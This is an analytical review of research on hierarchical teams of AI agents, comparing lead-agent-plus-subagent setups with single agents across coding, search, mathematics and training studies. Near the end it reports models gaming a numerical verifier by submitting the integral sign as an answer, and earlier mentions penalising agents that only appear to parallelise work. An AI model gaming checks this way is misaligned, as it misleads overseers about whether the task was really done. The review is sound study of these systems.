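The average advantage of delegation rises with the size of the job, and Codex's results improve at every step. The other two agents' results are less regular, and Claude Code's large loss on RepoZero accounts for nearly all of that benchmark's negative average. As with ReDel, the benchmarks being compared differ in more than size.

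Delegation's losses on small jobs are starker when only completely solved tasks are counted. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix one fault in existing software, delegation reduced Claude Code's successes from 83 to 59 and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59, while Codex stayed at 71. On the 28 LoopsBench tasks, delegation raised Claude Code's successes from two to six and Codex's from six to seven, while Kimi Code stayed at seven. Claude Code's four extra successes are the best sign in the study that delegation let an agent solve tasks it couldn't solve alone. But each set-up ran only once, and a four-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

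Li and colleagues gave the single agent and the agent with subagents the same time limit but did not limit their tokens. On LoopsBench, delegation multiplied token use by 4.5 for Codex, 3.7 for Kimi Code and 1.4 for Claude Code. For the price of one Codex run with subagents, a customer could have run the single agent about four times and kept the result that passed the most tests.

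## Do more levels, or a stronger leader, make a hierarchy better?

So far, extra levels of delegation have not helped models that weren't trained to use them. Using a stronger model as the lead agent improves a hierarchy, but no more than using that model improves a single agent. Giving the subagents a weaker model than the lead mostly saves money.

"Hierarchy" covers three choices: whether an agent has subagents, whether those subagents can start their own, and whether different roles use different models. An experiment that changes several of these together can't show which one mattered.

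### Adding a second level

Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the prompt, delegated only one level down. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, added a second level and tested two open models on 20 questions from each of two benchmarks. S-NIAH questions require the model to find one phrase hidden in a long text, while the answers to Oolong questions depend on nearly every entry in the text.

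| Benchmark and model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Oolong, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Oolong, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |

Depth 2 never beat depth 1, and it was much slower. Working alone, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question, compared with 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it once ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

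However, the test used 20 questions and a single run, and the scores at depth 1 and depth 2 differed by three questions at most. DeepSeek's rise from 0% on Oolong is also misleading. Wang found that the model on its own had worked out the answers but explained them at length instead of using the required format.

The texts were also too short for a second level to be useful. The Oolong texts had at most 65,536 tokens, so dividing them once gives pieces a model can read easily. If a lead agent can handle 100 reports and each subagent can read 100,000 tokens, one level of subagents covers ten million tokens, about as much as the largest inputs Zhang and colleagues used. A second level would be necessary only for longer inputs.

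*When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two benchmarks of longer tasks, Deep Research Bench II and AgentIF-OneDay. The researchers varied the maximum depth from one to three and the maximum number of agents from two to six, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Deeper trees and larger teams tended to score lower and use more tokens.

Theory also suggests that a fixed number of extra levels adds little. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) analyses agents that can each hold a limited amount of text. If the number of levels is fixed, a tree of such agents can solve no more kinds of problem than a single agent that summarises its history. If the depth can grow with the problem, and each agent's context grows polynomially, the tree can solve every problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Complexity theorists believe that this class is larger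 than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

This is because each agent waiting for a subagent keeps its own history. A chain of five waiting agents therefore holds about five context windows of text, which is a fixed multiple of what one agent holds, while a chain that lengthens with the problem has no such limit. A single agent that can save files has no such limit either, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer deep trees in an ordinary harness.

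By contrast, the agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained to delegate built deeper trees for deeper recipes and solved 88% of the hard ones. To judge whether the extra levels helped, these agents should be compared with a trained lead agent that has only one level of subagents. That lead agent could request every ingredient from its subagents, starting with the simplest, but its history would grow with each request.

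### Company-style and flat teams

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team organised like a company with a flat team that had the same roles. In the company, three managers decide who should draft the answer and how much checking it needs. A drafter then writes it, helped by a reviewer and sometimes a specialist, and a last layer puts it in the required form. In the flat team, seven agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

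The table gives scores out of 100, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, MuSiQue requires linking several facts, and SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short passages that may not contain the answer.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Flat team | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue, GPT-5 mini | 51.3 (2,778) | 50.3 (28,479) | 69.0 (11,408) |
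| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 (2,687) | 48.4 (25,209) | 57.6 (12,046) |
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 (2,370) | 14.6 (51,425) | 32.6 (12,322) |
| MuSR, GPT-5 mini | 29.0 (1,603) | 62.5 (13,419) | 64.8 (7,195) |
| MuSR, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 (1,328) | 69.0 (12,700) | 59.5 (5,994) |
| MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 (1,061) | 37.4 (25,600) | 34.0 (5,912) |
| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-5 mini | 31.3 (458) | 28.8 (15,683) | 63.4 (3,245) |
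| SQuAD 2.0, GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 (425) | 31.1 (13,021) | 63.1 (3,318) |
| SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 (240) | 28.2 (22,806) | 44.8 (5,188) |

The company beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. It also beat the single agent every time, but used 4 to 22 times as many tokens. The researchers did not let the single agent use that many tokens for longer thinking or repeated attempts.

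The large gains on SQuAD 2.0 probably come mostly from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. GPT-5 mini scored only 31 alone on a test that mostly requires copying a phrase from a passage. The score measures how closely an answer's words match the correct one, so if the correct answer is "1066", the reply "It happened in 1066" earns only 40 points out of 100. The company has an agent that puts the final answer in the benchmark's format, while in the flat team that agent is just one of seven contributing to the answer.

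The company also said more often that a passage contained no answer, doing so on 19% to 37% of the unanswerable questions, compared with at most 3% for the flat team and none for the single agent. A single agent told to answer briefly, and to say when there is no answer, might have achieved much of this improvement.

We can learn very little about hard tasks from static question answering of this kind. All the information is in the prompt, and a single agent needs fewer than 3,000 tokens, so its context never becomes crowded. The company doesn't divide the question either, because the drafter receives all of it. The experiment therefore tests layers of planning and review, but not delegation.

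On longer work, the evidence about leaders is mixed. Teams with a leader did better than teams of equals in CooperBench, worse on the 12-hour tasks described earlier, and about equally well on Kim and colleagues' financial questions.

The savings in tokens are easier to explain and more likely to carry over to other settings. In a flat discussion, every agent reads what all the others write, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the total reading. A company-style hierarchy reduces this by limiting which messages each agent reads.

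### A stronger lead agent

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) varied the lead's model and the subagents' model separately on all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a program-rebuilding benchmark. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6: Luna (small and cheap), Terra, and Sol (the strongest). The subagents, which always ran on Luna in this part of the experiment, investigated how the original program behaved, and the lead agent wrote and checked the code.

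| Lead agent's model | Score alone | Score with Luna subagents | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 37.4 | 42.5 | 5.1 |
| Terra | 47.1 | 51.6 | 4.5 |
| Sol | 57.7 | 60.5 | 2.8 |

Replacing Luna with Sol as the lead raised the team's score by 18 points, but the same change raised the single agent's score by 20. The stronger lead produced better programs because it was a better agent, not because it got more out of its subagents. A team led by Terra scored six points lower than Sol working alone, so cheap subagents did not make up for a weaker lead.

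The kind of work Sol delegated also mattered. When Luna subagents wrote code, the team scored slightly less than Sol alone. When they only investigated, the team achieved nearly half the gain of an all-Sol team, for 14% of the extra cost. On this benchmark, finding out what the program does is a large part of the job, and several agents can try different inputs at once. Sixteen Luna investigators ran the original program about 109 times per task, compared with 15 times for two investigators, and the score rose by 2.2 points. Adding more than four subagents to write or test code brought no improvement.

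None of this shows that teams extend the range of tasks a model can solve. The all-Sol investigating team scored 63.6 at $1.24 per task, while the single agent scored 57.7 at $0.38. The single agent worked for two and a half minutes per task at medium reasoning effort, so it may have had plenty of room to improve with a larger budget. Telling it to plan, write and then verify had already raised its score from 52.1 to 57.7, nearly as much as adding the team did.

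Samway and colleagues also found that teams generally gained more on easy tasks than on hard ones, the opposite of the result on crafting recipes. Their tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, a very large video-processing program. The difference may arise because a few minutes of investigation can reveal most of what a small tool does but very little of what FFmpeg does.

Delegating well seems to be partly a separate skill from general ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Luna scored about the same alone and were equally ready to start subagents. But Luna gained five points from its investigators, while Haiku's teams never did better than Haiku alone.

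### Large delegators and small searchers

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, ran a similar experiment on web-style research. A lead agent divided each question into sub-questions, and subagents searched a copy of Wikipedia for the answers. A separate model, always Qwen3-32B, wrote the final answer from their reports, so differences in writing could not affect the comparison. The test had 3,869 questions from five benchmarks, and each system attempted every question four times.

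When Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, did the searches, replacing a lead of the same size with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the searcher with DeepSeek as well added only 2.6 percentage points.

A question about the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, shows why the lead matters so much. DeepSeek, as lead, had its subagent find Hugh's father and then the father's mother. The small lead had its subagent find Hugh's mother instead. The subagent identified her correctly, but the search then continued through the wrong side of the family.

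The searcher's size may matter more when the lead is less capable. When Qwen3-14B led, replacing the 1.7B searcher with a second Qwen3-14B raised the score by 4.3 points, from 32.3% to 36.6%. The 2.6-point difference is therefore specific to a strong lead, which may write sub-questions that even a small model can handle.

To find out whether this arrangement does more than cut costs, we can compare it with DeepSeek working alone. A more lenient measure, in which a model judges whether each answer is correct in substance, gives these results:

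- DeepSeek alone: 57.9%.
- DeepSeek leading untrained 1.7B searchers: 57.4%.
- DeepSeek leading DeepSeek searchers: 61.2%.
- DeepSeek leading 1.7B searchers trained for this job: 61.7%.

Untrained small searchers therefore matched the single agent, and trained ones did slightly better. Cai and colleagues trained them on successful searches, including some where the first search failed and a second, reworded one succeeded. The trained searchers used 37% fewer tokens than DeepSeek did in the same role. This reduction is clear, but the evidence that the system can answer harder questions is weak, because the single agent did not have a matched budget and the results do not separate easy questions from hard ones.

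### Handing over the easy work

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) set out only to cut costs. Their harness, built on Claude Code, uses a frontier model as the lead agent and a small model on the user's hardware for the subagents. The lead agent writes the code, while the subagents find relevant files, reproduce bugs and run tests.

GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, with or without the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 as its subagent. Using the subagent cut GPT-6.1-Sol's cost from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. Paying a provider to run Qwen would bring the total to $0.81. On 694 search questions, both systems answered 663 correctly, and delegation cut GPT-6.1-Sol's cost by 59%.

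The baseline was already a hierarchy because it included Claude Code's usual subagents, which also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol. The lead agent used them on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, and they accounted for 53% of the cost. The experiment therefore measures the effect of cheaper subagents and new instructions for delegating, not the effect of having subagents.

| Subagents' model | Instructions | Tasks solved (of 50) | Cost of the frontier model |
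| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Standard | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | Standard | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5, 2B | Standard | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | New | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | New | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5, 2B | New | 30 | 34% |

Under the new instructions, the lead agent must delegate investigation and testing, make all code changes itself and check any reported fact that a repair depends on. MiniCPM5, a tiny model, solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks alone, but a team that used it as a subagent with these instructions solved as many tasks as the frontier model with its usual subagents. Strong subagents with the new instructions achieved the highest score, 34 out of 50, although the five extra tasks could be luck.

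Gu and Lin don't claim that performance improved, and their results don't show that it did. Lower costs could still let the system solve harder tasks on a fixed budget. For the price of one baseline run, a customer could run the Qwen version two and a half times and keep any solution that passed the tests. Whether that would help depends on how often the system succeeds when it retries a task it has failed, which the experiment did not measure. Retrying would also take longer, because the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with Qwen and 25 without.

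### Training the lead agent

The difference between Luna and Haiku suggests that training a model to lead could improve a hierarchy without making the model more capable in general. Three projects have tried this.

The base model for SearchSwarm, the web-research system described earlier, had to be trained to delegate. When Lan and colleagues gave it only the delegation tool and full instructions, it never used the tool. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 could delegate with instructions alone. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it scored 47.7% with no subagents, 50% with a bare delegation tool, and 57.7% with detailed instructions on how to brief subagents and check their work.

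Some of the training's benefit remained without subagents. On the 200 questions, the trained model scored 52% alone and the base model 43.5%. With subagents, the trained model scored 68.1% on the full benchmark, about 25 points above the base model alone. About a third of that gain therefore came from skills that also help a single agent, such as dividing a question into parts and keeping track of progress. The other 16 points came from the subagents and the extra context they provide.

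Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to organise its own thinking. In their system, AsyncThink, the lead agent writes a "fork" marker to send a sub-question to a copy of itself, continues thinking, and writes a "join" marker when it needs the answer. The model first learned this format from examples and then practised by reinforcement learning with the reward

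*R* = *A* + λ min(*η*/*c*, *τ*)/*τ*

Here *A* is the accuracy of the answer, *η* is the average number of subagents at work, *c* is the maximum number of agents that can run at once, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. The cap *τ* keeps the model from earning more and more reward just by keeping subagents busy.

The biggest gain was on a number puzzle in which the model has to reach a target, such as 888, in four different ways. AsyncThink found all four solutions 89% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a single line of thought and 70.5% for two independent attempts combined by voting. In one case, the lead agent had its subagent look for solutions that use multiplication while the lead tried other combinations.

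However, voting is a poor way to combine attempts at this puzzle, because a simple program can check every solution. Keeping all the correct solutions from both attempts would have been a stronger baseline. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, AsyncThink and four independent attempts with voting both scored 38.7%, but AsyncThink took 28% less time, measured by the longest chain of tokens the model has to write in sequence.

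The largest trained system is the Agent Swarm in Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy whose lead agent creates subagents during the task, gives each its own role, model, tools and context, and can run them in parallel. According to Lan and colleagues, Moonshot trained only the lead agent and left the subagents' model unchanged. Any improvement during training must therefore come from the lead agent's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the training used a measure called "Critical Steps", which penalises the lead agent for starting subagents that only make the work look parallel.

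Moonshot reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 over 4,000. These figures don't measure how much the swarm improves on a single agent. K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, ten points more than SearchSwarm, but its model has about 30 times as many parameters, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the swarm helps.

SearchSwarm and AsyncThink use only one level of subagents. Chi and colleagues propose letting a subagent lead subagents of its own, for instance to test three possible steps of a proof at once, but they leave that to future work.

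## What do large teams of agents on research and software projects show?

In 2026, large teams of agents solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This shows that such teams can do very hard tasks, but researchers hardly ever tested whether a single agent could have done the same. A few smaller studies did compare teams with single agents, and the teams mostly did better on research problems.

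### Twenty-three research problems

Lattimer and colleagues used ideas from research on human management to organise agents better. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol in three arrangements on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The published percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solved problems, and we can use these counts to calculate how uncertain the percentages are.

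| Arrangement | Problems solved | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% | 19–55% |
| Team of four | 13 | 57% | 37–74% |
| Phased organisation | 18 | 78% | 58–90% |

Agents that work together tend to settle on the same idea too early, but they can't correct each other if they work apart. The theorem prover described earlier is organised in phases to avoid this trade-off, combining a search for alternatives with checking by a team.

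The gap between the independent agents and the phased organisation is probably real. All three arrangements attempted the same problems, and the phased organisation failed only five. Even if the independent agents had solved all five, the phased organisation would have solved 15 others that they failed, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 15 to 5 only about 4% of the time. The evidence for each separate step is weaker. The team of four solved five more problems than the independent agents, and the phased organisation solved five more than the team of four. Even if the better arrangement in each comparison solved every problem the other did, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as five to none about 6% of the time.

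How much of the gain comes from organisation also depends on how many tokens each arrangement used. Exploring several ideas and having a team check each answer can easily use more tokens than a few independent attempts. The decisive comparison would give the independent agents the same number of tokens and let the same team of checkers choose among their answers.

A lead agent can also keep its subagents' ideas apart. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), about a method for minimising functions, includes a prompt for a lead agent that can use up to 64 subagents. Under this prompt, the lead agent must hide the currently favoured approach from most of them, group them by mathematical idea, and reassign some when too many pursue the same one. It may share ideas between groups only once their strengths and gaps are clear. It must not give up because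 the current approaches fail, or reply that the problem is open. These detailed instructions supply much of the judgement the lead agent would otherwise need.

### A lead agent with two students

*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) reports that single agents failed to find a formula for the amplitudes of interacting water waves that agreed with an exact but laborious calculation. The researchers then set up a hierarchy with a lead agent, the "PI" (principal investigator), and two "students".

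All three agents received the same question, the code for the exact calculation and a list of tests the answer had to pass. The PI assigned the tasks, wrote its own program for every proposed formula, and compared the results with the exact calculation. Each failed test became a task for the next round. To rediscover a known formula, the PI had to test four sizes of the problem, each at several wave frequencies, including some of very different magnitudes.

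This demonstration comes closer than most to showing that a hierarchy can do what a single agent can't. But the written procedure may have mattered as much as the students. A single agent might also have noticed that its formulas worked only under some conditions if it had to run the same tests after every proposal and started each round with a fresh context.

### Teams that share discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with equal numbers of agents working independently. The teams had no leader or assigned roles, and their members communicated through a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires novel problem solving, a team of *k* agents succeeded as often as 4*k* independent ones, and the advantage grew with *k*. A team reliably solved one task that no single agent could solve.

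Teams of four also did better than independent agents on two optimisation tasks. In one, agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. In the other, agents packed shapes made of squares into as little space as possible. The team scored 0.922, above the previous record of 0.894, while the best independent agent scored 0.893.

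Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. When an agent can see that a shorter program still works, the others can safely build on that program. Without such a measure, they may all adopt a bad idea. These results agree with the 12-hour experiments described earlier, in which leaderless teams beat both independent agents and teams with a lead agent. The results are evidence for letting agents communicate, but not for organising them into a hierarchy.

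### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports one of the best-known results in favour of hierarchies. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4, with subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of web research. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored 76%.

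In one example, the agents had to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The lead agent divided the work among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Delegation suits such tasks well because each look-up is easy and the difficulty lies in how many there are.

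Anthropic found that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

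This correlation doesn't prove that extra tokens cause better answers, but Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. In its view, separate context windows let a team use more tokens than one agent could. That argument was stronger in 2025, before single agents became good at summarising their own histories. Even then, switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's tokens.

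The system also needed rules written by people about when to delegate. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic therefore added instructions to the prompt to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and perhaps more than ten for complex research. The company advised against using teams when all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and considered most programming less suitable for teams than research.

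### When a simpler agent repeats the success

A hierarchy's success on an open problem doesn't show that the hierarchy was necessary, because a simpler agent might have solved it too. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the most capable system tested solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in the proof language Lean, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. On these problems, the more capable system's design saved money but didn't let it solve anything the basic agent couldn't.

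Few of the larger demonstrations include such a baseline.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, a system of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid whose motion starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time.

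OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a division of labour in which people made many of the decisions that a lead agent would make in a hierarchy:

- Researchers sorted the agents into groups that could communicate internally, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
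- Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.
- After the groups had explored different approaches, the researchers used Codex to collect the best ideas from each and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

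That group had around 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents did most of their thinking between messages.

The model may explain more of this success than the way the agents were organised. OpenAI used a new internal model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a further trained version during the project. To measure what the team added, OpenAI would have to give single agents running on that model the same problem, the same hint from the related solution, and a comparable budget.

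OpenAI's next large release, in October 2026, contained 372 results on open problems, almost all of which came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates this at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, too few for a team of 10,000 agents. The Navier–Stokes work used at least 6,500 times as much computation.

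About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, and Leech and colleagues rate at least three as of the highest theoretical interest. Single agents can therefore solve some very hard open problems. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made no publishable progress on roughly nine out of ten. These failures would make a good test of hierarchies. Researchers could give a sample of them to a team and to a single agent run repeatedly, allowing each approach the same total number of tokens. If the team solved many that the single agent did not, organisation would be the likely reason.

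### A 42-year-old conjecture

In December 2026, Google DeepMind's agents proved a case of the 1984 Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures the failure. The agents proved that in one family of number systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, a part of the class group called the 5-torsion subgroup has an average size of exactly 2.

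Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes Cogentic as a system that runs on an internal version of Gemini 4 and coordinates several agents to discover and develop proofs. Cogentic produced the initial discovery and the later advances. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided it and used a separate mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. DeepMind checked the main theorems in Lean.

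The model, the team of agents or Pagano could have been decisive here. An expert can recognise a dead end or a promising lemma when a lead agent might not. Length was also part of the difficulty, as the proof and a companion paper run to 261 pages, according to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Delegation can help with a long argument even if one agent found the central idea. To separate these contributions, Pagano or a comparable expert would have to guide a single Gemini 4 agent on a problem of similar difficulty.

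### One lead agent and 999 helpers

In the clearest example of a very large hierarchy, Anthropic's team of one lead agent and 999 helpers formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). Formalising a proof means writing it in Lean so that a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995.

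People supplied the top level of the plan. They gave the agents the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that an earlier project had proved. The lead agent had to divide and assign the remaining work. The helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. This probably relieved the lead agent of much of the coordination, since no agent could easily follow 999 conversations. An automatic grader checked each proof the helpers submitted.

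In the earlier project, dozens of agents and a researcher needed 11 days and about six billion output tokens. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. They succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it had been split into and showed which statements were ready to prove. The finished version contained 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic.

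The team of 1,000 used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. That improvement can't be credited to the hierarchy, because the team also used a newer model and started with the earlier lemmas.

The team saved time, since a single agent writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would need about 230 days to produce the same two billion tokens. But a single agent might eventually finish too, by proving the statements one after another, checking each in Lean, and keeping the same list of what remained. The project is therefore strong evidence that a hierarchy can organise a very large amount of known work, but weak evidence that it can make discoveries that a single agent could not.

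### Large programs

No single method can verify every program the way Lean verifies a proof, so teams of programming agents need other checks. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, by modelsdothings, describes two large projects that relied on checks available in existing tools. Anthropic had agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used the strict rules of the Rust programming language to catch mistakes and had a model compare screenshots with working examples.

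Anthropic's check also helped divide the work. The project used a trusted compiler for most files of a large program and the new compiler for a random selection. If the program then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agents could narrow the selection until they found it. This split one large failure into smaller ones that different agents could repair. According to the blog, these projects succeeded through many attempts and good verification, with little complex coordination. A single agent could use the same method, though more slowly.

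*Agensh* (2026) describes a system in which up to 1,024 agents organise themselves without a leader, because its developers think a lead agent's limited capacity holds larger teams back. On a project based on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, a single agent's work passed 33.89% of the tests, while the work of 1,024 agents passed 55.06%.

The larger team clearly did better, but each doubling of team size added only about two percentage points on average. The developers recommend the system for work with a fixed deadline, when it is possible to add agents but not time. Testing whether it also extends what a model can do would require comparing the team with one agent given many times longer to work, or with the best of many separate attempts.

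### Research without a reliable checker

The mathematical teams could test their ideas against a strict standard, and results are less impressive where there isn't one. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents worked for twelve weeks on topics set by 35 human laboratories. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined small language models, so their work was closer to AI research than mathematics is.

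The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded their own journal, but they produced few new ideas. They were good at finding mistakes when they could run the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly fixed errors in their own work before publishing it.

The agents in this experiment formed a community of researchers rather than a hierarchy, and there was no matching group of isolated agents, so the experiment can't show whether organisation helped or hurt. It does suggest that communication and mutual review don't produce new ideas by themselves. Judging whether a question was worth asking takes more than running the code to check the reported numbers.

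## Can a hierarchy's gains be made permanent and built upon?

Finishing a task does not make the model behind a hierarchy's agents more capable, and the next task of the same difficulty will take just as many agents and tokens. Some of the work may be reusable. The 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, started with 47 lemmas from an earlier project. But a lemma helps only with proofs that need it, and recursive self-improvement requires a gain that carries over to new tasks.

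There are two ways to keep a hierarchy's gains. Developers can train the model on what the hierarchy produced, so that it can give in one call answers that used to take many calls. Or agents can rewrite their own harness, which leaves the model unchanged but gives it better tools, instructions or organisation. Both have produced lasting gains in experiments, but outside toy problems, surprisingly little of the improvement came from delegation.

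### One round of amplification and distillation

In Christiano's plan, each round of amplification is followed by distillation, which trains a single model to give the amplified system's answers directly.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five small algorithmic tasks. One of them is equivalent to following a card through repeated shuffles of a 64-card pack, where every shuffle moves the cards in exactly the same way. The model receives a description of the shuffle and has to work out where a particular card will be after as many as 63 repetitions. A hand-written program, the decomposer, can split such questions and look up the effect of a single shuffle. Training then goes as follows:

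1. The model starts out guessing. The decomposer answers questions about two or three shuffles by look-ups alone.
2. The model trains on those answers until it can give them in one step.
3. The decomposer uses the model as a subagent to answer questions about four to seven shuffles. For six, it asks where the card will be after three shuffles, then where a card in that position will be after three more.
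4. The model trains on these answers as well, which lets the decomposer answer questions about up to 15 shuffles.

Each round doubles the number of shuffles the model can handle, so five rounds cover every question. In practice the rounds overlapped, and the model extended its range gradually. The system never needs more than one level of delegation, because the model already answers the sub-questions in one step. The finished model needs no decomposer, and it may solve the tasks by a different method.

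On all five tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) reports that the goal was to match ordinary training, because the researchers wanted a method for problems whose answers nobody can supply.

The experiment had no verifier. Its training signal was sound because the decomposer split questions correctly and its look-ups never failed. Mistakes can still build up from level to level. Assuming perfect imitation and independent mistakes, if the model is right 99% of the time at one level and each answer at the next level needs two right answers, accuracy at that next level is 98%. After four such rounds it would be 85%. In the experiment, accuracy did drop slightly from each level to the next, but the model still learned the tasks.

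The model could get correct answers to the harder questions only through delegation. But people had written the decomposer, which made the decisions that a lead agent would normally have to make. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether anyone can divide realistic tasks this way. The decomposer also never improved, so although each round made the next one possible, the system got no better at finding new ways to divide a question.

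### Learning from easier problems

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) raised a small model's score on 100 undergraduate integration problems from 1% to 82%, using a verifier but no hierarchy. The method generated easier versions of ten other problems, then easier versions of those, for a total of about 5,000. It then trained the model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these by reinforcement learning.

Two comparisons show that the easier versions mattered. The untrained model solved only 2% of the problems even with ten attempts at each, so the training did much more than make an existing ability reliable. Training on the ten original problems alone failed because the model hardly ever solved one and so had almost no successes to learn from. Its score never exceeded 3% and then fell to zero. The starting score was low partly because Simonds and Yoshiyama chose problems that GPT-4o could solve and the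 small model couldn't. The experiment therefore shows a small model catching up with a larger one, but it didn't test problems that no model can solve.

The verifier compared each answer numerically with the original integral near five random points. This took little compute and required no human solutions. The verifier was easy to exploit at first, and Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters after models submitted the integral sign itself as an answer.

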